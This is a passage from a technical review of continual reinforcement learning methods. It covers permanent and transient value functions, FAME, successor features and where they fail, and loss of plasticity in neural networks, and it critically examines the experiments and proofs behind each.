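The first test was a 5-by-5 grid with a goal in each corner. The agent started in the centre, moved at random, and had to predict the return with a discount factor of 0.9. Two goals gave a reward of 1 and the other two gave 0. The pair with a reward of 1 was on the left, right, top or bottom, and it changed every 50 episodes over a run of 500.

These tasks suit a permanent average. After subtracting the average over all four tasks, the values for "left pays" and "right pays" are exact opposites, as are those for "top pays" and "bottom pays". Values for other pairs, such as "left pays" and "top pays", are uncorrelated. When the task changes, the old and new values therefore have a correlation of −1 or 0, and carrying over the last estimate gives four times or twice the initial squared error of starting from the average, respectively.

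Anand and Precup compared their method with plain TD learning and with TD that reset its weights at every change. Over 30 runs, plain TD had a large error just after each change, and as its error on the new task fell, its error on the other tasks rose. The reset version did badly because it had to learn everything again. The permanent and transient pair had low errors on both the current task and the others. The ranking was similar when the agent used row and column features or saw the grid as an image. It was also similar in two further environments: a continuous version of the room and a four-room world in which the agent sees only the cells in front of it. The paper reports these results, too, as learning curves without final figures.

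### Updates on a timer

An agent in continual learning usually gets no signal that a task has ended. In the general version of the method, the agent therefore updates P every k steps and then multiplies T by a decay factor λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 and k to the length of a task gives the original method.

In the tabular case, one such update changes the full prediction from P + T to P + (b + λ)T. If λ equals 1 − b, the prediction stays the same and the update only moves knowledge from the fast part to the slow one. With a smaller λ, each update also moves the prediction back towards P, and T has to relearn what was lost. Combining a small k with a small λ is therefore risky, because T has little time to recover between updates.

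Anand and Precup tested many combinations of k and λ in a 6-by-6 grid with two goals, whose rewards of 1 and −1 swapped every 50 episodes. They compared the results with Q-learning, a TD method that learns the value of acting as well as possible. As expected, small values of k worked best with large values of λ, and larger k allowed more decay. For every k they tried, at least one λ beat Q-learning, so in practice a user could fix one setting and tune the other. But the two tasks are opposites, which is the case where carrying over old estimates does the most harm.

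### JellyBeanWorld and MinAtar

In the larger tests, the agent received no signal when changes occurred. JellyBeanWorld is an endless grid scattered with red, blue and green items. The agent sees the nearest 11 by 11 cells. Green items always give a reward of 0.1. One of the other two colours gives 2 and the other gives −1, and these two rewards swap every 150,000 steps. The second test used MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and switched every 500,000 steps to a random choice of Breakout, Freeway or Space Invaders.

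The baseline was DQN, the standard deep version of Q-learning with replay. Anand and Precup also tested DQN with a much larger replay buffer, and a "multi-head" DQN with a separate output layer for each task, which has to know which task it faces. Their own agent, PT-DQN, used two networks of reduced size so that the comparison would be fair. In the main runs, with 30 seeds each, PT-DQN did best in both environments. The figures below come from the tuning runs, which used three seeds and 1.5 million steps, and show each agent at its best setting:

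| Agent | JellyBeanWorld, reward per step | MinAtar, average return |
|---|---|---|
| PT-DQN | 0.268 | 20.5 |
| Multi-head DQN | 0.247 | 15.7 |
| DQN | 0.192 | 13.1 |
| DQN with a large buffer | 0.055 | 11.4 |

PT-DQN had the advantage of being tuned over 60 combinations of settings in JellyBeanWorld, compared with four for each of the other agents. But luck in the search can't explain its lead over DQN there, because all 15 combinations with a transient learning rate of 0.001 beat DQN's best result. Its lead over the multi-head agent is much smaller.

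The large buffer, which held 250,000 transitions compared with 8,000 for ordinary DQN, did the most harm in JellyBeanWorld, where old rewards contradict new ones. Once it was full, transitions from periods with the opposite rewards made up 60% of its contents for the first 100,000 steps after each swap. If the agent had collected red and blue items equally often in every period, the average stored reward during those steps would have been 0.2 for the good item and 0.8 for the bad one. The bad item would have kept the higher average until 125,000 steps into each 150,000-step period. The buffer did less harm in MinAtar, where old rewards stay correct, as they did in the tasks that CLEAR learned.

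It is less clear that PT-DQN did well because of its permanent network. With λ = 0.75 and a transient learning rate of 0.001, the reward per step stayed between 0.257 and 0.268 across permanent learning rates from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸. At a rate of 10⁻⁸, with updates only every 10,000 steps, the permanent network probably learns very little. Much of the gain may come from the decay, which multiplied all the transient network's weights by 0.75 every 10,000 steps. In a four-layer network, ignoring the bias terms, this cuts the output to 0.75⁴, or about 32%, of its previous size, which removes most of an outdated preference. A DQN whose weights shrink on the same schedule would test this explanation, but Anand and Precup did not include one.

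PT-DQN also lost its advantage over DQN when DQN had a larger network. In another JellyBeanWorld experiment, Anand and Precup doubled DQN's capacity and compared it with a PT-DQN of the same total size. DQN learned more slowly at first but caught up, and its performance did not drop afterward, even when they extended its run to six million steps. They conclude that splitting the value function helps when an agent is small relative to its environment.

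### Different features for each part

In the 2023 experiments, both parts used the same kind of features, so P could fit details of the task that had just ended. *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Anand and Precup, 2026) gave each part its own features. P should then learn what stays the same across tasks, such as the map of a city, and T should learn what is temporary, such as a closed road.

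The clearest example is a chain of 20 states that the agent walks through in order. The true values are the sum of a fixed curve and a second curve, whose weight changes from task to task. Each new weight is 0.25 times the old one plus a random number. Each of the 30 runs had ten tasks of 75 episodes. When the permanent and transient value functions could both use both curves, the permanent one moved towards the values of each finished task in turn and never settled. When it could use only the fixed curve, it reached the right answer after one task, and the agent's error at the start of each new task was lower.

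The coefficient of 0.25 is also the correlation between successive tasks, so starting from the average gives two thirds of the expected squared error of carrying over the last estimate. At a coefficient of 0.9, carrying over would have given only a fifth of the error of starting from the average. The result supports separate features for tasks that change abruptly, but it can't show that they help with slow drift. It also depends on the researchers knowing which curve was fixed. Their control experiment used a seven-state chain with a goal at each end. The agent adapted within five episodes of each change, but the researchers had again given it the right feature from the start, since T's only feature was a light intensity tied to the location of the reward.

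### The convergence theorem and its gaps

The 2023 proofs covered only predictions stored in tables. The new theorem covers predictions that are weighted sums of features, and shows that the expected updates of the permanent part, P, and the transient part, T, converge to a unique pair of solutions. The proof relies on two time scales. The permanent step size shrinks much faster than the transient one, so P is almost constant while T converges, and T can be treated as already converged when analyzing P. Anand and Precup first find where T converges for any fixed P, then substitute that solution into the update for P.

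They assume that each part's features are bounded and linearly independent, that the agent follows a fixed policy, and that it soon visits states in their long-run proportions within each task. They also assume that task boundaries are observable and that each task is an independent random draw from a finite set. Successive tasks in their own 20-state chain are correlated, which violates the independence assumption.

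Two further conditions are missing. First, the proof requires T to converge within each task, but T's step size shrinks towards zero over the agent's lifetime. If every task has the same length, T will eventually move too little to adapt to a new one. The tasks would have to grow longer, or the step size be reset at the start of each task.

Second, the two sets of features have to overlap. P learns from the difference V − P, which equals T, so it can learn only what T can represent at the same states. Suppose P has a single feature for cell 3 of the corridor and T has a single feature for cell 4. T is then always 0 in cell 3, so P keeps its starting value there, even if that value is wrong. Every starting value is a fixed point, so the solution isn't unique, even though each part's features satisfy the theorem's conditions. The 20-state chain avoids this problem because T had both curves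 and P had one of them.

### A fast table beside a slow network

For larger problems, Anand and Precup kept a neural network for P and replaced the transient network with a lookup table. A network spreads each update over many situations, which is useful for lasting knowledge but can spoil a quick, local correction.

The program turns an observation into a set of items, each recording what is visible at one position. It then hashes the set with MinHash, which is more likely to give two sets the same code the more items they share. The code selects a bin with a fixed number of slots, each storing the values for one observation. A new observation takes an empty slot or replaces the least recently used one, and its values start at the average of the others in the bin. A setting controls how much the neighbouring slots contribute to a prediction and share in its updates.

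The first large test had five states and five actions. The agent saw each state only as a random photograph from the CIFAR-10 image category that stood for it. One action gave a reward of 1 and usually led to the next state. The rewarding action changed without notice every 100,000 steps in a run of 600,000. Over 30 runs, the new agent recovered from each change faster than the baselines. The main baseline, PQN, recovered slowly. PQN is a form of deep Q-learning that trains on batches of experience from parallel copies of the environment.

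Adding elastic weight consolidation or continual backpropagation to PQN made little difference. The first penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier learning, and the second regularly reinitialises a few of the network's units. The task evidently needed a fast way to correct the values, which neither method provided.

Both parts of the new agent were necessary. A version with two neural networks, as in 2023, failed to learn a useful policy, which Anand and Precup attribute to unstable updates. The table alone also failed, because it was too small. Each of its two copies had room for 512 observations, but even the smallest version of the test had 1,250 photographs, 250 in each category.

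The second test was Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. It earns a reward the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements in an episode. The rules never change, but the agent's data shift as it improves, because it needs wood and stone before it can make an iron pickaxe. Craftax therefore tests learning in a large world more than recovery from changing rewards.

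With 1,024 parallel games and ten seeds, the new agent reached a return of 10 in under 50 million steps, about twice as fast as the better of two PQN settings. It reached 15 within 150 million, while PQN needed more than 200 million. Elastic weight consolidation and continual backpropagation again added little. The agent also learned successfully when Anand and Precup used only two parallel games and three seeds.

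The new agent needed fewer steps than PQN, but with 1,024 parallel games each step took about twice as long, because the program writes observations into the table one after another. Its 150 million steps therefore took about as long as 300 million PQN steps, and PQN would have reached a return of 15 in less time. With two parallel games, the running times were much closer: 16 to 18 hours for the new agent and 14 to 15 for PQN. The method makes more sense for a robot, which can't be run as a thousand parallel copies, than for a fast simulator.

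### FAME: storing actions instead of values

When tasks have different scoring systems, a game with high scores dominates an average of values. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with FAME, a method whose slow part learns which actions to take instead of what they are worth. A *fast learner* trains on the current task. When the task ends, a *meta learner* trains to reproduce the actions that worked in the tasks so far, using a small buffer of states and actions that, like the buffer for P, contains no rewards. In MinAtar, the buffer received the last 12,000 of each task's 500,000 steps.

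At the start of each task, FAME briefly tests the previous fast learner, the slow meta learner and a randomly initialised network, then starts from whichever collects the most reward instead of always relying on the meta learner. This avoids having to guess whether the correlation with the last task is high enough. When the buffer already held data from the new game, FAME chose the meta learner 95.1% of the time. It then penalised the fast learner early in training for departing from the meta learner's choices.

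Sun and colleagues compared FAME with other agents on ten random sequences of seven MinAtar tasks, with three seeds each. The table gives the scores on each game after the whole sequence. *Forward transfer* measures how much faster an agent learns new tasks than one that starts each task from scratch.

| Agent | Breakout | Space Invaders | Freeway | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset for each task | 6.51 | 3.29 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
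| Fine-tuned from the last task | 10.62 | 4.95 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Large replay buffer | 10.71 | 3.24 | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| PT-DQN | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| FAME | 14.54 | 18.72 | 1.69 | 0.16 |

The large buffer slightly hurt performance in the 2023 MinAtar tuning runs, but here it matched FAME on forward transfer, probably because stored experience helps when a game returns. Its low final scores show that it was much worse than FAME at keeping old skills.

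PT-DQN's scores are close to zero, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the permanent network's limited ability to retain knowledge. That explanation fits the tiny learning rates in the 2023 experiments, but the test is harsh because the permanent network is meant to be a base for corrections, not a policy in its own right. Sun and colleagues also write that they reinitialised all the learners except the fine-tuned one at each new task, which would have erased the knowledge they meant to measure if it included PT-DQN's permanent network.

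Further tests show that the value of old knowledge depends on how similar the tasks are. On ten variants of the full Atari game Space Invaders, simple fine-tuning had a forward transfer of 0.65, about the same as FAME's 0.63, though with only three seeds. On sequences of ten different robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, fine-tuning had a forward transfer of −0.27, so starting from the last task was worse than starting from scratch. The two versions of FAME scored 0.02 and −0.003, so they avoided this harm but learned new tasks no faster than an agent starting from scratch. They were better at retaining what they had learned, ending with average success rates of 0.73 and 0.77 over all ten tasks, compared with 0.49 for the best rival. FAME requires known task boundaries, so it can't yet replace the timer-based version of permanent and transient values when tasks change without notice.

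## Where successor features fail: poor reward features and changing dynamics

Successor features need more favourable conditions than permanent and transient value functions do. The reward features have to fit the cumulant, and the transitions have to stay the same. Both conditions held in the T-maze.

### Small errors that add up along a path

Suppose a cumulant is zero everywhere except at a goal. If ordinary states share reward features with the goal, the weights that fit the goal's reward also predict a small reward in those states. McLeod and colleagues point out that minimising the squared error is likely to bring these false estimates only near zero. Successor features then add them up. If an agent wrongly predicts a cumulant of 0.05 on each of 20 steps, at a discount of 0.95, the error in the value is

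0.05 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95¹⁹) = 0.05 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) / (1 − 0.95) = 0.64

The squared error of each immediate prediction is only 0.0025, so the regression gives little warning.

Whether such errors add up or cancel depends on the data. Suppose cells 3 and 4 of the corridor share one reward feature, equal to 1 for a move right from either cell. The true cumulant is 0 from cell 3 and 1 from cell 4, so with equal visits the weight settles at 0.5. The prediction for cell 4 is then 0.5 instead of 1, but the prediction for cell 1 is 0.77, close to the correct 0.729, because the excess reward predicted at cell 3 roughly offsets the shortfall at cell 4. If the agent spends more time near the goal, so that four in five samples come from cell 4, the weight rises to 0.8 and the prediction for cell 1 rises to 1.23. Off-policy learners are especially prone to such errors because they rarely visit states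 in the proportions that the target policy would.

In the continuous T-maze, McLeod and colleagues tested poorer reward features for the part of the system that chooses actions, which uses successor features and GPI to predict the agent's intrinsic reward. In the main experiment, they had built these features by hand, dividing each hallway into thirds. In the test, they used a general-purpose tile coding with eight overlapping two-by-two grids. The agent now had about three times as many features, but even after they searched for the best settings again, it could not learn a behaviour that reduced its prediction errors.

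The placement of the features probably explains this result. With two tiles along each side of a unit square, a tile is about half a unit wide, or six of the agent's steps. A third of a side hallway is only 0.13 units long, so the hand-made features separated each goal from its surroundings much better. The test is only indirect evidence that false cumulants add up, because the intrinsic reward, unlike the cumulants, isn't zero along the path. But it shows that the method can fail completely with features that look reasonable.

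### Learning the features from images

A neural network could learn the reward features φ and the successor features ψ together by reducing the TD error φ + γψ′ − ψ, where γ is the discount and ψ′ is the next state's successor features. This fails because the network can reduce the error to zero by giving every state the same features. For example, with γ = 0.9, setting φ = 0.1 and ψ = 1 everywhere gives 0.1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0. This failure is called *representation collapse*. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports it in a small two-room grid world, where the successor features of different states became almost identical and the agent performed poorly.

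Their alternative, Simple Successor Features (Simple SF), has two losses:

L(w) = ½ · [R − φ(S′) · w]²

L(ψ) = ½ · [R + γ · max ψ(S′, a′) · w − ψ(S, A) · w]²

The maximum is over the next action a′. The first loss changes only the reward weights w. The second is the usual Q-learning loss with the value written as ψ · w, and it trains the whole network, including the encoder that produces φ. Collapse is no longer a solution, because a network that encodes every state identically can't give different states different values.

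Chua and colleagues tested Simple SF on images from grid worlds, a three-dimensional set of four rooms, and simulated walking robots. In the grid worlds and the four rooms, the agent alternated between two tasks and met each one twice. When the researchers emptied the replay buffer at every change, Simple SF matched or outperformed DQN and earlier successor-feature methods over five seeds. Its advantage was smaller when they kept the buffer. In one grid world, a rival method that also pushed the features of different states apart did slightly better.

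### Does the loss produce successor features?

Chua and colleagues also argue that minimising these losses minimises the ordinary successor-feature loss, so that the network learns true successor features. Their proof doesn't establish this. Write e for the list of TD errors φ + γψ′ − ψ, one for each feature. The ordinary loss moves ψ in the direction of e. If φ · w predicts the reward exactly, the loss L(ψ) moves it in the direction

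(e · w) w

Chua and colleagues correctly describe this as a projection onto w, which discards the part of e perpendicular to w. Learning therefore stops once e · w is zero, even if e is large.

The corridor gives a simple counterexample. Suppose the first feature marks arrival at the goal and the second marks every other move. Only arrival is rewarded, so w is (1, 0). For an agent that always goes right, the true successor features of cell 1 are 0.729 and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A network that outputs 0.729 and 50 predicts the same value and has the same loss, because the second number is multiplied by zero. If every other move then gets a reward of −0.1, w becomes (1, −0.1). The true successor features immediately give the correct value, 0.729 − 0.271 = 0.458, while the network's features give 0.729 − 5 = −4.271.

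One might expect the changes in w during training to solve this, because a single ψ that fitted enough different weights would have to be correct. But the network receives w as an input, so it can give a different ψ for each w. For example,

ψ(s, a, w) = Q(s, a, w) · w / (w · w)

makes the loss zero whenever Q is the correct value function. This ψ holds the value of each action under the current reward and no other information about the future. The grid-world networks had 256 features, so for each state, action and w, the loss fixes one combination of 256 numbers and leaves 255 free. Training might still favour good solutions, but that would be a fact about neural networks and not a consequence of the proof.

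The measurements are inconclusive. Chua and colleagues compared the trained features with the exact successor representation using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged between 0.32 and 0.34 after training, but untrained networks already scored 0.24 to 0.26 when the agent saw only part of the grid, and 0.11 when it saw all of it. We shouldn't expect perfect agreement, because the exact representation uses one feature per state and the network uses others, but correlations this low only weakly support the claim. A separate network could also decode the exact representation from the learned features with little error, but this requires only that the features identify the agent's position, since the decoder can learn the exact representation for each position by itself.

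The good results may also arise because the network receives w as an input, and w changes with the task. The network could be using w to identify the task and then outputting the values it learned for that task. Giving DQN the same w as an extra input would test this. A more direct test of the successor features would be to freeze the network, set w to fit a reward the agent has never encountered, and check whether ψ · w predicts the values of the same behaviour under that reward.

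### Eigenvectors as reward features

In *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (November 2026), Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz avoid learning successor features by using eigenvectors as reward features. Let P stand for averaging over the next state and action under a fixed policy. This averaging only multiplies an eigenvector φ by a number λ, its *eigenvalue*, so two steps ahead the average is λ²φ, and so on. The successor feature is therefore

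ψ = φ + γPφ + γ²P²φ + … = (1 + γλ + γ²λ² + …) φ = φ / (1 − γλ)

At a discount of 0.9, an eigenvalue of 1 gives a factor of 10 and an eigenvalue of 0.5 gives 1.82.

Suppose an agent moves between two rooms and changes rooms on a quarter of its steps. A feature equal to 1 in both rooms has eigenvalue 1. A feature equal to 1 in the left room and −1 in the right has eigenvalue 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If each step from the left room gives a reward of 1 and each step from the right gives 0, both features have a weight of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected discounted sum of each feature is its current value times 10 for the first feature and 1.82 for the second. The left room's value is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1.82 = 5.91, and the right room's is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1.82 = 4.09. If the reward moves to the right room, the second weight becomes −0.5 and the two values swap.

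In the formula, features that vary slowly across the environment have eigenvalues near 1 and large factors, so small errors in their weights add up to a large error in the value. Features that alternate quickly have small factors because their contributions cancel along a path. Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz keep the slowest 128 of 336 eigenvectors in their maze. If the agent fits the weights well, most of the reward that these 128 can't represent belongs to the fast eigenvectors, where errors do little harm, so these features have an advantage over arbitrary tiles.

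The eigenvectors depend on the policy, however, so they would change whenever the agent's behaviour did. Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz therefore compute them for a fixed *reference policy*, which in the experiments is a random walk. The agent estimates how much reward a random walker would collect after each action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. With exact values, predictable moves and a single goal, this always leads to the goal, because each chosen action either reaches it or leads to a state whose value is at least 1/γ times as high, and values are bounded, so they can't keep rising.

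The guarantee fails when there are also penalties. Suppose the only way to some cheese is a narrow passage between walls of lava. A random walker would probably step into the lava, so the values get lower closer to the passage. The agent therefore avoids the passage, although walking straight through would be safe.

The fixed policy is a more serious restriction for an agent that keeps many predictions, because every GVF has its own target policy. Some target policies have too few eigenvectors. For "always go right" in the corridor, with a discount of 0 on reaching the goal, averaging over the next state moves every feature back by one cell, and after four steps every feature is zero. The only eigenvector is non-zero only in cell 1, so it can't describe a reward at the goal. Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz handle asymmetric transitions by averaging the walk with the same walk run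 backwards in time. This changes little for a random walk, but it turns a one-way walk into one that goes both ways equally often. The eigenvector formula therefore doesn't work unmodified for the T-maze's shortest-route policies.

The experiment used a maze of 84 cells in which the goal switched between two places every 250,000 steps, with five seeds. One version of the agent computed its eigenvectors before training, from a random walk of a million steps. The other recomputed them every 1,000 steps from its own recorded transitions. Both earned nearly the maximum return, with brief drops when the goal moved, while Simple SF and DQN lost most of their return at each change. The second version did worse when it used its own average behaviour as the reference policy instead of the random walk.

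Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz warn that the comparison isn't on equal terms. The first version knew the whole maze in advance, and the second received the number of its cell, while the other agents saw only images. The new agents also updated their reward weights at every step with a learning rate of 0.003, while Simple SF updated its weights every 16 steps at 0.00001. Chua and colleagues had used 0.0001 for Simple SF in their own grid worlds, ten times the rate used here. The results show how quickly an agent can adapt when it knows the transitions, but not that it would keep this advantage if it had to learn them from images. The walls also never moved, and moving them would have changed the eigenvectors.

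### When the transitions change

Successor features describe where the agent will go, so they change when the transitions do. When the corridor's floor becomes slippery, the successor feature for the goal falls by a different factor in each cell. The reward is still 1, so the regression leaves w unchanged, and no single value of w would fix every prediction. The agent has to relearn its successor features by TD, with the same delays as plain TD. Replay sped up this learning in the T-maze, but here it slows the adjustment because the buffer is full of moves made before the floor became slippery.

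One response is to learn the transitions explicitly and recompute the successor features from them. Lawlor and Brown (2026), in *ATLAS*, describe an agent that builds a map of places and the moves it has observed between them. Every few episodes, it calculates all the successor features at once by inverting a matrix. They tested it in a grid of four rooms, one of which was locked at first. After 100,000 steps, the locked room opened and the goal moved inside. The agent found the new goal within a few thousand steps. At 200,000 steps, the goal returned to its old place, but the room stayed open and offered a shortcut. The agent used the shortcut and did better than it had before the room opened.

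Successor features account for only part of the agent's success, because the agent uses them to choose a destination but finds the route by an ordinary search of the map. The comparison agents hadn't learned even the first task in the time allowed, so they aren't a useful baseline. Lawlor and Brown also restarted the agent's exploration at each change, which requires knowing when the changes happen. The agent can only add to its map, so it can record a door that opens but can't remove one that closes.

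### A chain of slower copies

In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (May 2026), Chua, Precup and Richards let the transitions drift and kept Simple SF as the learner. To stabilise it, they added *synaptic consolidation*, a method based on a model of how connections between brain cells retain memories. Each network weight has several copies, u₁ to u_K, arranged in a chain. The agent uses only u₁, which learns from data in the usual way. After each learning step, neighbouring copies move towards each other:

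u₁ ← u₁ + (g₁/C₁) · (u₂ − u₁)

u_k ← u_k + (1/C_k) · [g_(k−1) · (u_(k−1) − u_k) + g_k · (u_(k+1) − u_k)]

u_K ← u_K + (1/C_K) · [g_(K−1) · (u_(K−1) − u_K) − g_K · u_K]

The copies behave like beakers of water joined by tubes, where C is the width of a beaker and g is the width of the tube to the next one. The middle equation applies to every copy between the first and the last. The last copy also leaks slowly towards zero. In the paper's theoretical analysis, the beaker width doubles and the tube width halves at each step along the chain, so each copy changes about four times more slowly than the one before it.

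For example, let g₁ = 1/8, C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 2, and suppose every copy of a weight is 1 when a run of misleading data pushes u₁ to 0. On the next step, u₂ pulls u₁ back up to 0.125 and falls only to about 0.94. If the disturbance is brief, u₁ soon recovers most of its old value, but if it lasts, the slower copies gradually move toward the new value of u₁. Unlike permanent and transient value functions, the chain has up to nine speeds and makes a single prediction. The updates between copies can't use Adam, because it would rescale the small steps of the slow copies and remove the differences in speed.

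### Mild, moderate and severe drift

Chua, Precup and Richards used two kinds of environment, with five seeds each. In the slippery Four Rooms, a random action sometimes replaced the agent's own, with a probability that followed a noisy wave between 0 and 0.45. A green box gave a reward of 1 and a yellow box −1, and these rewards swapped every five million steps. The other tests used four bodies from the MuJoCo physics simulator, which had to walk or run forward while their mass changed every ten episodes, following a noisy wave. With episodes of 10,000 steps and runs of two million, the mass changed only about 20 times per run, so this drift was closer to a series of small jumps than to continuous change.

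The experiments compared consolidated successor features with consolidated Q-values, which attach a chain to an ordinary value network. The table shows which did better as the limit on drift increased. In MuJoCo, 100% is the largest change in mass the simulation could handle.

| Environment | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery Four Rooms | Successor features | Successor features | Successor features |
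| Half-cheetah | Q-values, with little gain from the chain | Successor features | Successor features |
| Humanoid | Q-values, with little gain from the chain | Successor features | Successor features |
| Walker | Q-values | Q-values | Successor features |
| Quadruped | Q-values | Q-values | Successor features |

The paper reports these results mostly as learning curves, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences. Adding the chain helped more than resetting parts of the network. The chain also seems essential for the two most complex bodies, the quadruped and the humanoid, where successor features learned poorly without it.

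The advantage of consolidated successor features under severe drift also depended on the pattern of the drift. The waves in the table are periodic, so old masses come back and a slow copy can retain useful information about them. When the wave no longer repeated, consolidated successor features still did better on the half-cheetah and walker, but consolidated Q-values did better on the quadruped and humanoid. For a third pattern, a random walk pulled back towards an average mass, one appendix of the paper describes the two methods as about equal and another gives successor features the advantage. Chua, Precup and Richards suggest that successor features lose some of their advantage because they are predictions, and the mass is harder to predict when it doesn't follow a cycle.

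It is also doubtful that most of these networks learned successor features. They used the Simple SF losses, which constrain only the product ψ · w. For three of the four bodies, w itself can hardly have changed, unless its weights began extremely close to zero. The agent updated w once every ten steps, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁸ for the walker and humanoid and 10⁻⁹ for the quadruped. Adam moves a weight by roughly its learning rate per update, so over two million steps each reward weight could move by about 0.002, or 0.0002 for the quadruped.

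This also removes the 2024 argument's assumption that φ · w predicts the reward, since w was almost fixed and the reward-prediction loss doesn't train φ. The agent is then just a value network with ten outputs and a nearly constant last layer, so for these three bodies, comparing successor features with Q-values mainly compares two network designs. The half-cheetah and the Four Rooms are better evidence, because their reward weights had a learning rate of 0.001 and could adapt. The Four Rooms is also the only one of these tests in which both the rewards and the transitions changed, and consolidated successor features did best there at every level of drift.

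Chua, Precup and Richards checked whether a larger network could explain the results. They enlarged several versions of TD3, the ordinary value-learning method they used for MuJoCo, and none matched the consolidated successor features on the humanoid. But they didn't enlarge the version with the chain, which is the closest competitor. A better control would give TD3 the same chain and layers as the successor-feature network, including a fixed last layer. If it did equally well, the benefit would come from the architecture and the chain, not from predicting future features.

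## Neural networks that lose the ability to learn

A learner with a constant step size lags behind a moving target, but the lag does not grow as the changes accumulate. A neural network, however, may fit each new target more slowly than the last, and after many changes hardly at all, even though the new targets are no harder. This is called *loss of plasticity*, and it is caused by changes in the network's weights.

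Predictions that are weighted sums of fixed features don't seem to lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives evidence that even deep networks keep their plasticity if every layer is linear. The Critterbot and the T-maze agents used fixed features, so their only problem was lag. The predictors at the water-treatment plant were ordinary neural networks, so they could also lose plasticity.

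### Telling it apart from forgetting and lag

Researchers can test a network for forgetting by returning it to an old task and measuring its error before it trains there again. They can test for lag by holding the target still and checking whether the error shrinks away as training continues. To test for loss of plasticity, they can train a copy of the network and a newly initialised network on the same new target for the same number of updates. If the copy ends with the larger error, the network has lost plasticity. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines plasticity loss by this comparison. A network that only forgets, or only lags, should do as well as the new one.

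The result depends on the choice of new target. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) uses the target a + sin(10⁵ · f(x)), where f is another randomly initialised network. The factor of 10⁵ makes the sine vary unpredictably from one input to the next, so earlier learning doesn't help. The constant a is the tested network's average prediction. Without it, a new network, whose outputs start near 0, would have an unfair advantage over one that had learned to predict large values.

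Agents are harder to test because they collect their own data, and one that learns slowly may simply be exploring badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) avoids this problem by using a series of stored policies. It computes the value of sampled states under each policy from complete returns, then trains one network to predict these values for each policy in order. The network took longer and longer to fit them unless it started each policy with new random weights. These are the kind of predictions a GVF makes, and neither exploration nor bootstrapping can explain the slowdown.

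### Digits, Atari games and a walking robot

In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits to predict the outputs of a random network, which they replaced 30 times. Each set of targets got the same number of updates, and the final error rose from one set to the next, most of all in small networks. Networks with about a million weights got better at fitting new targets. The researchers also trained saved copies of agents from different stages of learning Atari games on random targets for 50,000 steps. In most games, the later copies fit these targets modestly less well.

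Their remedy, InFeR, adds extra outputs to the network and trains each to keep producing 100 times what it produced before training began. If an extra output starts at 0.02 for some state, its target there is 2 throughout training. The network has to keep its features varied enough to produce these outputs, even though they predict nothing useful. Ten such outputs improved Rainbow, a heavily tuned descendant of DQN, on average over 57 Atari games, mainly in games where it had played much worse than people. They slowed its learning in some others. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed that harm, which suggests that the extra outputs had been using capacity the network needed to learn the game.

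In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a Rainbow agent on five Atari games in rotation, with 20 million frames per visit. The agent did fairly well on its first visit to each game. On later visits it learned more slowly and usually ended with a lower score, and eventually it stopped improving. By the tenth visit to Alien, its weights changed only 20% as much as on the first, compared with 75% for an agent that had played only Alien. The rotating agent's prediction error was still large, so it had plenty left to learn. There were only five runs because each took over a month.

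How much plasticity the agent lost depended on how much the games differed. When it rotated through variants of a single game, it clearly lost plasticity in Breakout but did better on each return to a variant of Freeway.

The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). A simulated ant-like robot with eight joints earned reward for moving forwards. Every two million steps, the researchers drew a new coefficient of friction between 0.02 and 2, so the robot had to relearn its walk. Over 100 runs, robots trained by PPO with its standard settings walked well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Retuning PPO's optimiser, Adam, helped a lot, but performance still fell after the first two changes. PPO largely kept its ability to learn when the researchers also added L2 regularisation, which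 penalises large weights, either alone or with their own method, continual backpropagation.

Dohare and colleagues then kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. Standard PPO improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. Only its own policy and data had changed. Experiments on this robot usually stop at three million steps, just before performance starts to fall. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to the robot both forgetting a good way of walking and then being unable to learn another. They acknowledge that in reinforcement learning, a network's ability to learn is hard to separate from its ability to collect useful data.

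Their image experiments don't have that problem. A network learned to tell apart two classes of photograph, such as cats and houses, then two more, and so on. Its accuracy on early pairs was as high as 88%. By the 2,000th pair, it did about as well as a linear network, or worse.

### How a network gets stuck

Most of these networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If a large update makes a unit's input negative for every observation, its output is always 0. Small changes to its incoming weights then don't affect any prediction, so the gradient for those weights is 0 and they stop changing. The unit is then called dead, and it stays dead unless changes in earlier layers make its input positive again for some observations.

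In the agent that rotated through Atari games, fewer than 1% of the units in the last hidden layers were still active. Abbas and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a pair, one for positive input and one for negative, so that one of the two is nearly always active. With this change, the agent performed at least as well on later visits as on its first in all five games. It still had to relearn each game from scratch, so the change restored plasticity but did not prevent forgetting.

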